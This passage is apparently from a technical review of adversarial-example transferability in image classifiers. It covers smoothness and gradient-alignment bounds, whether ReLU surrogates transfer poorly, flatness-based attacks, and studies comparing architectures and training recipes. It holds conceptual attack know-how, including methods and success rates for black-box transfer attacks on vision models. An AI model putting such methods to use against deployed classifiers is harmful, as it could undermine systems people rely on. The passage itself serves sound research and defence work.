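Some researchers argue that an adversarial example transfers if the surrogate's and the target's gradients point in similar directions (gradient alignment) and change slowly as the image changes (model smoothness). On this view, an activation function such as ReLU matters only through its effect on alignment and smoothness. They base this on a short calculation of how much a step computed on the surrogate raises the target's loss.

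### How much a step raises the target's loss

Let J be the target's loss and δ the attacker's step. Moving from x to x + δ in a straight line changes the loss by the sum of the small changes along the way:

J(x + δ) − J(x) = ∫₀¹ δ·∇J(x + tδ) dt.

If the gradient stayed the same along the line, the sum would be δ·∇J(x), which is the linear estimate behind FGSM. In a model with smoothness constant β, the gradient changes by at most βt‖δ‖ over a fraction t of the step. The resulting error in the linear estimate is at most ∫₀¹ βt‖δ‖² dt, or (β/2)‖δ‖². The rise in the target's loss therefore lies within these limits:

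δ·∇J(x) − (β/2)‖δ‖² ≤ J(x + δ) − J(x) ≤ δ·∇J(x) + (β/2)‖δ‖².

If the step follows the surrogate's gradient, δ·∇J(x) is the length of the step times the length of the target's gradient times the cosine between the two gradients. For a step of length 0.1, a target gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.2, this linear estimate of the change in the target's loss is 0.04. With β = 1 the error is at most 0.005, so the loss rises by between 0.035 and 0.045. With β = 10 the error can reach 0.05, so the change is between −0.01 and 0.09. The table adds two other cosines.

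| Cosine | Change in loss, β = 1 | Change in loss, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.195 to 0.205 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.035 to 0.045 | −0.01 to 0.09 |
| 0 | −0.005 to 0.005 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

Smoothness ensures that adversarial examples transfer when the surrogate's and target's gradients align, and limits transfer when they don't, so smoothness alone doesn't make a target hard to attack. On a rough target, the same perturbation might work much better or much worse than the cosine similarity between the gradients suggests.

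The β in this calculation belongs to the target. The surrogate's smoothness may affect which step the attacker chooses, but it makes no difference after that. So the calculation gives no reason to expect a ReLU surrogate to fail against a smooth target. Transfer depends on the cosine between their gradients, which predicts transfer more reliably when the target is smooth.

The calculation also works only for short steps. With β = 10, the lower limit is positive only for steps shorter than 0.08. An FGSM step with ε = 16/255 moves each of the 150,528 entries of a 224-by-224 colour image by 0.063, so its length is 24.3. With the same gradient length and cosine, the linear estimate is then 9.7 and the possible error is 296β, so the lower limit is positive only if β is below about 0.033. At realistic budgets, the calculation explains why alignment and smoothness should matter, but it can't predict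 success rates.

### Guarantees for smooth models

Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, turned this calculation into bounds on the probability of transfer. They count an example as transferring if both models classify the original correctly and both misclassify the changed version. Their lower bound assumes that both models have a smoothness constant of at most β over the whole input space, that the attack fools the surrogate with probability at least 1 − α, and that the step has a length of at most ε. (This ε limits the length of the whole step, not the change to each pixel.) For untargeted attacks the bound is

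P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) − c_F(1 − α)]/(ε − c_G) − [ε(1 − α)/(ε − c_G)]·√(2 − 2S).

Here η_F and η_G are the error rates of the surrogate F and the target G on unmodified inputs, and S is the smallest cosine between their gradients over all inputs and labels. c_F and c_G are roughly the distances an input has to move along each model's gradient before a wrong label wins. For each input, the calculation starts with the lowest loss of any wrong label at the adversarial example and subtracts the loss of the true label at the original input. It then subtracts βε²/2 for the surrogate, or adds it for the target, and divides by the length of the gradient. c_F is the smallest result over all inputs, and c_G is the largest. A larger β lowers c_F and raises c_G, and both changes weaken the guarantee.

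The theorem shows the direction in which alignment and smoothness affect transfer, but its guarantee is so weak that it gives little idea of how much transfer to expect. Suppose that ε = 1, α = 0.05, both error rates are 5%, c_F = 0.9 and c_G = 0.3. If the cosine is at least 0.95 for every input, the formula guarantees a transfer probability of at least 14%. If the lower limit on the cosine is 0.9 instead, the result is negative and guarantees nothing. The formula also guarantees nothing when the surrogate and target are the same flawless classifier and the attack always works, even though transfer is then certain. In that case it reduces to 1 − (ε − c_F)/(ε − c_G), which can't be above zero because c_F is never larger than c_G for a single model.

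The upper bound has the same smoothness assumption and adds a limit B on the length of both models' gradients:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G)/(ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S′)/2)) − βε²).

The formula applies only if its denominator is positive. The numerator contains the two models' average losses on unmodified inputs. S′ is the largest cosine between their gradients, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives to a wrong label on any unmodified input. The square root appears because a single step can't point exactly along two different gradients, and the best direction for both is halfway between them. If the gradients are at right angles, that direction still has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so orthogonal gradients don't rule out a step that fools both models.

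With average losses of 0.05, ℓ_min = 2, B = 2, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 6.1% for orthogonal gradients and 6.3% for identical ones, so alignment hardly affects the bound. At ε = 0.4, the bound is 21% for orthogonal gradients and 42% for identical ones. Raising β to 10 at ε = 0.4 makes the denominator negative, so there is no bound. A single confident mistake on an unmodified input also removes the bound, because it brings ℓ_min close to zero.

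Yang and colleagues used the theory to train groups of networks that vote together and resist attack. Their training method, also called TRS, penalises both the cosine between the members' gradients and the size of the largest gradients near each training image. Under a 50-step PGD attack on MNIST with full access and a per-pixel budget of 0.1, a group trained with both penalties kept 93.0% accuracy, while a group trained with only the cosine penalty had 0.0%. They also made adversarial examples on groups of ordinary networks and tested them on the TRS group. At a per-pixel budget of 0.4, the TRS group kept more than 85% accuracy on MNIST, against 20.2% for the next best defence.

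These results fit the claim that low alignment is not enough to stop transfer. They are weaker evidence about smoothness, because the second penalty acts on the size of the gradient rather than on how fast it changes. Small gradients weaken any attack, whether or not the model is smooth as the theorems define it.

### Bounds for ReLU networks

These theorems don't cover ReLU networks, which have no finite β because their gradient jumps. The usual derivation replaces β with an upper bound on the loss's second derivatives, which can give badly wrong estimates for a ReLU network. For example, a target with a single input could have the loss J(x) = 20·max(0, x). At x = −0.05 the slope and the second derivative are both zero, so the second-order estimate of the change from a step of +0.1 is zero, but the loss rises by 1.

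One can repair the estimate by keeping track of the jumps. Suppose the step crosses several jumps, the k-th at a fraction t_k of the way, where the gradient changes by Δg_k. Leaving aside any curvature between the jumps,

J(x + δ) − J(x) = δ·∇J(x) + Σ_k (1 − t_k) δ·Δg_k.

In the example, the gradient jumps once, halfway along the step. There δ·Δg = 0.1 × 20 = 2, and half of this is the missing 1. A cruder version uses only ω, the largest change in the gradient within reach of the step. The error of the linear estimate is then at most ω‖δ‖ for any network, including ReLU networks. In the earlier example with a linear estimate of 0.04, ω = 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.01, so the rise is between 0.03 and 0.05.

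How well the linear estimate works on a ReLU network therefore depends on the size and number of the gradient jumps that the step crosses. The network behaves much like a smooth one if the step switches hundreds of units that each change the gradient slightly, but not if a single unit carries a large weight.

Averaging is another way to make the theory fit. One can replace the loss J with its average under random noise,

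J_σ(x) = E[J(x + ξ)],

where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel. If J's gradient is never longer than B, the averaged loss has a β of at most about 0.8B/σ, even for a ReLU network. The bounds then apply, but to the average loss around the adversarial example and not to the loss at the example itself. In the worst case the two differ by Bσ times the square root of the number of pixel values, a factor of 388 for a 224-by-224 colour image. A useful theorem would have to show that the difference is much smaller in practice.

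*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) restates the lower bound with a local measure of smoothness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives at each data point. The theorem uses the highest value, and comparisons between models use the average over the data. A local measure is practical because nobody can search the whole input space for β. But the correction to the linear estimate depends on curvature between the original image and the adversarial example, which a measurement at the original image doesn't bound.

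The local measure can also make a ReLU network look smoother simply because the network is more confident, regardless of any nearby jumps in its gradient. Between these jumps, the network's outputs are linear functions of the image, so all the curvature comes from the loss function applied to them. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is the probability that the model gives to the true label and w is the gradient of the difference between the two outputs. If w has length 10, the eigenvalue is 25 at p = 0.5 but only about 1 at p = 0.99.

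Yang and colleagues also proved a theorem for two-class problems that needs no gradients, so it covers ReLU networks. If both classifiers have error rates of at most e, and the attack shifts the distribution of inputs by at most ρ in total variation (the largest change in the probability of any event), then an attack that fails on the surrogate with probability α fails on the target with probability at most α + 2e + ρ. This bound is uninformative for adversarial examples that keep their true label. Such an attack moves nearly all inputs into the region where the surrogate is wrong, which unmodified inputs rarely enter, so ρ is at least 1 − α − e and the bound exceeds 1.

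### Simple surrogates

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the linear estimate alone. With full access the cosine would be 1, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box gain that remains after transfer. At a cosine of 0.2, the attacker gets a fifth of that gain.

They identify three influences on transfer. Targets with large input gradients are easier to attack from any surrogate. Surrogates work better when their gradients align with the target's. They work worse when retraining them on a fresh sample of data greatly changes their loss at a given point, because the attacker is then likely to find a peak in the loss that exists only in that surrogate.

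Model complexity links the three. Demontis and colleagues use the term to mean a model's capacity to fit its training data, which they lowered by regularisation, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights). On their account, less complex models have smaller gradients and more stable losses. These models are harder to fool as targets and more useful as surrogates.

They tested this on the MNIST digits 8 and 9, training each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a separate 5,900. The models included linear classifiers, support vector machines, random forests and a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Each model had a weakly and a strongly regularised version. The strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average, even when trained on a fifth of the data. Gradient alignment correlated with the ratio of the target's error under transfer to its error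 under white-box attack. The main findings were the same on a collection of Android apps, where the attacker inserted up to 30 features into malware to make it look harmless.

The two versions of the ReLU network had the same architecture and differed only in weight decay (0.01 against none). The regularised version was the better surrogate, with p-values below 0.01 on the digits and of 0.02 on the malware. Training therefore affects how well a ReLU network works as a surrogate, even when the activation is unchanged. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness, because weight decay can change the gradient's size, stability and direction at the same time.

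Simple surrogates aren't best for every kind of attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts doctored examples into the target's training data to lower its accuracy. The best surrogates for poisoning were mostly those regularised about as strongly as the target, and for support vector machines a more variable loss was even associated with better transfer. Demontis and colleagues explain that the loss the poisoner maximises is already fairly stable for most classifiers, so gradient alignment matters more. If this is right, simplicity helps with adversarial examples because it makes the surrogate's loss more stable, and it should help less when that loss is already stable.

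Gradient alignment alone can't explain why transfer between two networks is often stronger in one direction, because the cosine similarity of their gradients is the same in both. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) raised this objection to similarity-based explanations in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. In their ImageNet tests with a five-step attack, 58.7% of examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG13, while 15.9% of those made on VGG13 fooled DenseNet-121. The size of the target's gradient could account for some of the difference. Wu and colleagues proposed another cause, the roughness of the surrogate's loss.

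### Iterated attacks on a rough loss

An iterated attack follows the surrogate's gradient at a series of new points, so the surrogate's own β matters. Take a surrogate gradient of length 2 and a path of length 0.1. With β = 1, the gradient changes by at most 0.1 and turns by at most 3 degrees. With β = 10, it can change by 1 and turn by 30 degrees. Suppose the surrogate's gradient starts at 78 degrees to the target's, a cosine of 0.2. A turn of 3 degrees lowers the cosine to 0.15 at worst, but a turn of 30 degrees can lower it to −0.32, so later steps could undo the effect of earlier ones on the target.

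The attacker suffers no such loss on the surrogate, since each new gradient is correct for the surrogate at the point where it is computed. This would explain how an iterated attack can fool the surrogate on almost every image and still do poorly on other models.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the surrogate's gradient consists of a broad trend, which other accurate networks share, and local noise, which they don't. To remove the noise, they averaged the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added:

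G(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇J(x + ξᵢ).

This estimates the gradient of the averaged loss J_σ. They measured the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's over 5,000 images for two pairs of ImageNet networks, VGG13 with VGG16 and DenseNet-121 with VGG13. The averaged gradient had a higher cosine similarity than the ordinary one, and the similarity kept rising as they averaged more copies.

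They also split the gradient of a ResNet-34 surrogate into a part along G and a part perpendicular to it. In the case they plotted, a small move in either direction fooled ResNet-34. A small move along G also changed DenseNet-121's predicted label, but even a large move in the perpendicular direction did not.

The variance-reduced attack uses G in place of the ordinary gradient. Wu and colleagues compared it with I-FGSM at ε = 15 on the 0-to-255 scale, allowing each attack 100 gradient computations per image. I-FGSM took 100 steps, while the variance-reduced attack took five and averaged the gradients from 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. The table shows some of the success rates.

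| Surrogate | Target | I-FGSM | Variance-reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG19 | 42.9% | 72.6% |
| VGG19 | ResNet-34 | 27.6% | 60.7% |
| VGG13 | ResNet-152 | 14.3% | 33.5% |
| VGG13 | VGG19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

The smaller number of steps doesn't seem to explain the gains. In the separate test with five ordinary steps, adversarial examples made with DenseNet-121 fooled VGG13 on 58.7% of images, compared with 62.2% for 100 steps and 82.2% with averaging.

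Averaging the gradient also helped one-step attacks. On CIFAR-10, FGSM examples made on ResNet-20 fooled a DenseNet on 71.6% of images with the ordinary gradient and 90.0% with the averaged one. So gradient noise reduces transfer from the first step, not only by misdirecting later steps.

Smoothing the gradient barely helped when the surrogate was LeNet, a small early network with only 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its FGSM examples fooled the DenseNet on 28.7% of images with the ordinary gradient and 29.0% with the averaged one. Wu and colleagues attribute this to LeNet's low accuracy, which suggests that it had not learned the same boundaries between classes as the DenseNet. The result fits the second-order bounds, since a stable gradient does not help transfer if it is poorly aligned with the target's.

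Small networks again made better surrogates, provided they were accurate. On MNIST, FGSM examples from a network with two hidden layers fooled one with eight on 49.4% of images, while examples from the eight-layer network fooled the two-layer one on 29.2%. A network with no hidden layers did best, fooling the eight-layer network on 64.4%. Wu and colleagues give all these networks test accuracies above 98%, which can't be right for the one without hidden layers, since linear classifiers reach only about 92% on MNIST. They admit that they don't fully understand why deeper networks make worse surrogates.

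The ImageNet networks in these tests all use ReLU in their standard forms. Averaging therefore made ReLU surrogates much better without changing their activation or weights, though it required more gradient computations. Wu and colleagues did not test whether ReLU caused the roughness.

Later methods build on the same idea. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021), which introduced VMI-FGSM, likens transfer to a trained model's generalisation to new data, and uses gradients from points near the image to stabilise each step. Other methods smooth the surrogate itself. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) cites several that do this by fine-tuning a trained surrogate, motivated by the results of Wu and of Yang. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that heavy adversarial training makes surrogates smoother, but adversarial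 examples made on them transfer worse.

### The dispute over flatness

Methods such as RAP search for flat regions of the surrogate's loss. This idea comes from research on training, where models tend to do better on new data if small changes to their weights change the loss little. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) cites this observation as the inspiration for work on flat adversarial examples.

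For years the evidence was only experimental. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced the PGN attack, reports that flatness improves transfer but states that a theoretical analysis is lacking. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which introduced the MEF attack, also states that this analysis is lacking.

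Flatness guarantees transfer in one case. Suppose the target's loss is the surrogate's loss shifted by a small amount s, so that J_target(x) = J_surrogate(x + s). If the surrogate is fooled everywhere within a distance ρ of the adversarial example, and s is no longer than ρ, the example also fools the target. Real networks don't differ by a simple shift, so the guarantee doesn't hold for them. Suppose instead that the input is a single feature running from 0 to 1, and that the surrogate's prediction changes from right to wrong at 0.3 and the target's at 0.8. An example at 0.7 can sit in the middle of a wide, flat region where the surrogate is wrong, but the target still classifies it correctly. An example at 0.85 fools both models, even if the surrogate's loss is steep there.

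Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, write that the link between flatness and transfer is widely believed but lacks an established theoretical basis. They derived a bound on transfer and concluded that greater flatness doesn't necessarily improve it. They therefore designed their attack, TPA, to optimise a more tractable stand-in for the bound, rather than maximise the surrogate's loss or flatness alone.

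A bound published the following year, in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), seems to support the opposite view. It covers an adversarial example x̂, a set of surrogates and a whole population of possible targets, where a low risk R means a successful attack:

R_target(x̂) ≤ max R_surrogates(x̂ + v) + D/c₁ + c₂r + ε_PAC.

The maximum runs over all shifts v no longer than ρ, so it is low if x̂ fools the surrogates throughout its neighbourhood. D measures how far the population of targets differs from that of the surrogates. The term c₂r comes from considering only a small region of inputs, and ε_PAC accounts for the finite sample of surrogates.

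Flatness lowers the maximum but doesn't affect D. If D is large, the right-hand side stays high however flat the region is, and the bound guarantees little. Flatness protects an example against small differences between surrogate and target but can't make up for large ones. The paper itself states that a flat minimum should improve transfer if the attacker also controls the discrepancy between models, which agrees with the conclusion of Fan and colleagues.

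Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that attackers have been measuring flatness badly. They distinguish two measures around an adversarial example x′, both over shifts v of length at most ρ:

Ψ₀ = max [J(x′) − J(x′ + v)] and Ψ₁ = ρ·max ‖∇J(x′ + v)‖.

Ψ₀ is the largest nearby fall in the surrogate's loss, and RAP in effect tries to keep it small. Ψ₁ depends on the steepest nearby gradient, which PGN limits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues warn of "deceptive flatness", where a flat patch lies next to a steep drop. Their attack minimises a weighted average of Ψ₀ and Ψ₁, and in their tests on ImageNet-type images it transferred better than six earlier attacks.

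Ψ₀ is never larger than Ψ₁, because a loss can't fall by more than its steepest slope times the distance. An example with a truly small Ψ₁ therefore has no steep drop within the distance ρ. If PGN produces examples with deceptive flatness, it must be checking too few points or too small a neighbourhood, and better sampling might fix this as well as a new measure would.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also claim a theoretical guarantee of transfer. Part of it follows from the definitions. The weighted average is at least Ψ₀, so near x′ the surrogate's loss can't fall by more than that average. To get from the surrogate to the target, they borrow a bound from research on models that must work on new kinds of data. They also assume that adversarial examples more often fool the targets on which they have a higher loss, and support this with examples made on a single surrogate, Inception v3, and tested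 on seven other models. The pattern is plausible, but it relates a target's loss to its own error rate and doesn't show that the target also fails where the surrogate's loss is flat. The derivation also requires the attack's objective to have second derivatives everywhere, which rules out ReLU networks such as the Inception v3 used in the test.

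## The view that shared architecture and features decide transfer

Gradient alignment can predict transfer, but it doesn't explain why separately trained networks have similar gradients. One explanation is that they have learned the same features, meaning patterns in the image that help to predict its label. Some of these patterns are so faint that an attacker can reverse them within the perturbation budget, and every network that relies on them then fails. On this view, architecture matters because it influences which features a network learns. The activation function is one part of the architecture, and changing it affects transfer only if the network then learns different features.

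### Fragile features

Suppose that in every photograph of a cat, a checkerboard pattern makes neighbouring pixels alternately 0.01 brighter and 0.01 darker, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that photographs of dogs have the reverse pattern. No person would notice, but a network could add up 10,000 pixels with alternating signs, and the pattern would then contribute +100 for a cat and −100 for a dog. An attacker can turn one pattern into the other by changing each pixel by 0.02, less than a third of the commonly used limit of 16/255. This change fools any network that relies mainly on the checkerboard, but it has no effect on a network whose first layer averages each block of two by two pixels. The pattern cancels out within each block, so that network has to learn to use other features.

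Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real image collections are full of such patterns. They changed training images slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the wrong class the network had assigned. The new labels looked like mistakes to a person, yet a new network trained only on these images classified unmodified test images correctly far more often than chance. If the changes had exploited quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful from them. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples from the original network, as expected if both effects depend on shared features.

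There is also reason to expect different architectures to rely on different features. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, cite research in which convolution acted as a filter that kept fine detail, while self-attention, the core operation in transformers, kept coarse structure. They also cite their own earlier work on video classifiers, where the design of the first layer made some frames, such as every fourth one, easier to attack.

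### Sixty-nine ImageNet networks

Hwang and colleagues attacked 69 published ImageNet classifiers and tested the examples from each on all the others to find out which parts of an architecture are associated with strong transfer. They chose networks with accuracies between 79% and 83% to keep differences in accuracy from distorting the comparison, and excluded those trained on extra data or by distillation (learning to imitate another network). They used 5,000 images and 50 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255.

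For two networks A and B, let X be the set of images that both classify correctly, and let x_A and x_B be the adversarial examples made from image x on A and on B. Their similarity score is

SAT(A, B) = log max{s, (100/(2|X|)) · Σ [1(A(x_B) ≠ y) + 1(B(x_A) ≠ y)]}.

The sum runs over the images in X, and 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The small constant s avoids taking the logarithm of zero. So the score is the natural logarithm of the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the two directions. Its maximum is log 100, or about 4.6.

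The attack method hardly affects which pairs score highest. On eight of the networks, scores from PGD and the stronger AutoAttack had a correlation of 0.98.

But the score averages both directions, so it can't show that transfer is weaker in one of them. In tests by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, adversarial examples transferred between DenseNet-121 and VGG13 at rates of 58.7% in one direction and 15.9% in the other. This pair would get a score of log 37.3, or 3.62, the same as if both rates were 37.3%. The claim that ReLU networks make poor surrogates for smooth targets concerns only one direction, so the scores can't test it directly.

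Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components, such as its normalisation, activation and type of attention. They recorded which components differed in each of the 2,346 pairs and trained a regression model to predict the score from these differences. They then shuffled the values of one component at a time and measured how much the predictions changed.

The base architecture (for example, convolutional network or transformer) mattered most for transfer. The input stem (the first layers that process the pixels) and the input resolution mattered about as much as normalisation, activation and attention. Depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately to save computation, made little difference.

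This ranking can't isolate the effect of the activation, because activation and base architecture are closely tied in these networks. Of the 69 networks, 47 are convolutional and 22 are transformers, hybrids or networks built from simple fully connected layers. All 22 use GELU (two also use ReLU), but only three of the convolutional networks use it. When two components nearly always change together, a regression can predict from either one. The importance of the base architecture may therefore include some of the effect of GELU, and the importance of the activation may include some of the effect of attention.

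The three convolutional networks with GELU are the most informative cases. Hwang and colleagues sorted all 69 networks into ten clusters, so that adversarial examples made on one network tend to fool the others in its cluster. The table shows the clusters of some of these networks. The stride is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions of a filter. When it equals the filter's width, the stem cuts the image into separate patches.

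| Network | Main operation | Input stem | Normalisation | Activation | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 7×7, stride 2 | Batch | ReLU | 6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolution | 4×4, stride 4 | Layer | GELU | 2 |
| Swin-T | Attention | 4×4, stride 4 | Layer | GELU | 2 |
| ViT-S | Attention | 16×16, stride 16 | Layer | GELU | 1 |
| ConvMixer | Convolution | 7×7, stride 7 | Batch | GELU | 8 |
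| PoolFormer-M48 | Pooling | 7×7, stride 4 | Group | GELU | 8 |
| ViT-B with large patches | Attention | 32×32, stride 32 | Layer | GELU | 9 |
| BoTNet-26 | Convolution, some attention | Three 3×3 layers | Batch | ReLU | 4 |
| HaloNet-50 | Convolution, some attention | Three 3×3 layers | Batch | SiLU | 4 |

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, but it falls in the same cluster as the Swin transformers, away from the ResNets. ConvNeXt and Swin both use GELU, but they also share their patch stem, layer normalisation and much of their training recipe, because ConvNeXt's designers rebuilt a ResNet along the lines of Swin. Their clustering together therefore may not mean that GELU matters more than the choice between convolution and attention. ConvMixer and PoolFormer also use GELU, but they are in a different cluster from Swin, with networks that use ReLU or SiLU.

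Other cases are also evidence against the activation function as the deciding factor. ViT-B with 32-pixel patches uses GELU and attention, but most of the others in its cluster are convolutional networks with ReLU. BoTNet-26, which uses ReLU, is in the same cluster as HaloNet-50, which uses the smooth SiLU. The 25 networks with GELU are spread over five clusters. The three networks with leaky ReLU share a cluster, but they also share an unusual design that splits the channels at each stage.

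Input resolution could affect transfer independently of features. When two networks took images of different sizes, Hwang and colleagues resized the adversarial example before testing it, which can blur the perturbation and weaken the attack. Of the 18 networks on their list that take 256 by 256 pixel images, 16 are in three clusters that contain no network of any other resolution. Shared design and training may account for part of this clustering, but resizing probably makes networks with different input sizes look less similar than they are.

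If shared features cause shared failures, two networks should make similar mistakes on ordinary images when adversarial examples transfer between them. Hwang and colleagues found some evidence for this in a positive correlation between the score and the overlap in misclassified images. They also averaged the outputs of every pair of networks and measured how much this reduced the error rate. The reduction tended to be smaller for pairs with higher scores, presumably because averaging corrects fewer mistakes when both networks make the same ones. They call this second correlation strong, but it is −0.32, so the score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the reduction.

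### The effect of the training recipe

Two networks with the same architecture can also learn different features if their training differs. Hwang and colleagues measured this with groups of ResNet-50 and ViT-S networks. The last column of the table converts the average score back into a success rate. (Because the score is a logarithm, this is a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when rates vary.)

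| Networks compared | Number | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, different random starts | 21 | 4.23 | 69% |
| ResNet-50, different learning rates, weight decay or schedules | 28 | 4.05 | 57% |
| ResNet-50, different training recipes | 22 | 3.27 | 26% |
| ViT-S, different random starts | 16 | 4.21 | 67% |
| ViT-S, different learning rates or weight decay | 9 | 4.22 | 68% |
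| ViT-S, different training recipes | 7 | 3.44 | 31% |
| All architectures | 69 | 2.73 | 15% |

The recipes differed in data augmentation, for example, or used self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from unlabeled images. The average score is lowest across the 69 architectures, so Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture contributes more than training to the differences between networks.

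Their figures can also be read as showing that the recipe matters more than the architecture. With ResNet-50, changing the recipe lowers the success rate from 69% to 26%, and changing the architecture as well lowers it by only about 11 more points, to 15%. Even on the logarithmic scale, the recipe accounts for 0.96 of the total drop of 1.50. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the 69 networks also differ in their recipes, so the final drop isn't due to architecture alone.

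The effect of the recipe may be slightly overstated, because a few of the 22 ResNet-50 networks have a modified stem. But the drop of more than 40 points occurred between networks with the same activation, so any comparison of published models needs caution. If a ReLU network and a GELU network come from different laboratories, the difference in recipes alone could make transfer between them weak.

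### From convolutional networks to transformers

The claim about ReLU looks most plausible for transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, since the usual surrogates use ReLU and the usual transformers use GELU. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes four transformers. ViT cuts the image into large patches and processes them all at the same scale. PiT and Swin reduce the resolution in stages, as convolutional networks do. Visformer combines attention with convolution.

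The table shows attack success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and with an ensemble of four surrogates (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3) that the attacker fools at the same time. LinBP and BPA, described earlier, replace ReLU's slope. IAA replaces ReLU with softplus and rescales the residual branches. All the attacks use MI-FGSM's momentum.

| Attack | VGG-16 | MobileNet v2 | Inception v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
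|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 53.4% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| LinBP | 87.7% | 81.2% | 47.5% | 18.9% | 22.7% | 44.0% | 37.2% |
| IAA | 81.7% | 74.7% | 55.2% | 19.5% | 30.1% | 41.9% | 40.7% |
| BPA | 96.9% | 94.5% | 84.9% | 41.4% | 50.2% | 75.1% | 65.3% |
| MI-FGSM on the ensemble | surrogate | surrogate | surrogate | 32.2% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 65.3% |

Success varies widely even among targets with the same activation. ViT, PiT and Swin all use GELU, yet the ensemble's success rate on them ranges from 32.2% to 65.3%. The activation can't explain this gap. With a single surrogate, the success rates on Inception v3 and VGG-16, which both use ReLU, differ by more than the rates on Inception v3 and Swin.

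Softening ReLU's slope also mostly helps more against the convolutional networks than against the GELU targets, while the claim about ReLU requires the opposite. LinBP raises the success rate by an average of 23 points on the three convolutional networks and 8 on the four transformers. The gains are 21 and 10 points for IAA, and 43 and 35 for BPA. In relative terms, BPA does help more on ViT, where it multiplies the success rate by 2.9, compared with 1.7 on VGG-16. However, VGG-16 started at 57.9%, so no attack could have multiplied its rate by more than 1.73. LinBP, which didn't reach this ceiling, multiplied the rate by 1.5 on VGG-16 and 1.3 on ViT.

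Attacking the ensemble instead of ResNet-50 alone more than doubles the success rate on all four transformers, although the three added surrogates are also ReLU convolutional networks. Under the theory of shared features, this may be because a perturbation that has to fool four networks can't depend on a feature that only one of them uses, so it is more likely to damage features that transformers also use. MBA, an attack that samples many variants of its surrogates' weights, raises the ensemble's success rate to 53.7% on ViT and 82.1% on Swin.

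GELU is only one of the differences between these targets and a ResNet. Transformers use attention, most split the image into patches, and most use layer normalisation where ResNets use batch normalisation. They also usually need a different training recipe, with more data augmentation. The ensemble fools Visformer more often than it fools any other transformer. ReLU could be the reason, because the version that Hwang and colleagues examined uses both ReLU and GELU, but Visformer also has batch normalisation and the same type of stem as ResNet-50. Isolating the effect of the activation function requires comparing networks that differ in nothing else.

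Similarity doesn't explain the results in the opposite direction well either. Wang and colleagues tested ten attacks designed for transformers, using ViT-type surrogates. All ten fooled VGG-16 more often than they fooled PiT, and eight fooled it more often than they fooled Swin. One of them, TGR, reached 80.3% on VGG-16, 75.1% on Swin and 61.3% on PiT. VGG-16 shares far less with ViT than Swin and PiT do, so it must be an easy target. This fits what Demontis and colleagues found, that some targets are easy to attack from any surrogate, for example because they have large input gradients.

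### A separate measure of similarity

Hwang and colleagues define similarity by transfer, so in their study attacks transfer better between similar networks by definition. Testing the claim requires a measure of similarity that doesn't involve attacks. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly a layer responds to each pair of input images, then compares that pattern with the pattern from a layer in another network. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and they averaged it over all pairs of layers.

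Klause and Bunzel compared 20 convolutional networks and found an average similarity of 0.45. Similarity ranged from 0.32, for VGG11 with batch normalisation and DenseNet-201, to 0.57, for SqueezeNet and MNASNet, which are both small networks meant for mobile devices. When they compared only layers at similar depths, the range widened to between 0.40 and 0.75.

Neither version correlated consistently with attack success. For each surrogate, Klause and Bunzel calculated four kinds of correlation between its similarity to the other networks and how often its examples fooled them. They found signs of a correlation when the surrogate was AlexNet, a VGG or a DenseNet, but none when it was a ResNet or RegNet. These correlations may be noise. AlexNet had some of the highest correlations for the PGD and FGSM attacks, but the success rates of its examples differed by only seven points across all targets.

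They also trained a decision tree to predict success rates. For targeted black-box attacks, 96% of its predictions on held-out pairs were within one percentage point of the true value. For PGD and FGSM, it did worse than a model that always predicted the average. The good result is weak evidence about the role of similarity, because the tree also received the number of layers in each network, which largely identifies the network. The same 20 networks appeared in the training and test pairs, so the tree could have learned which networks are hard to fool without using similarity.

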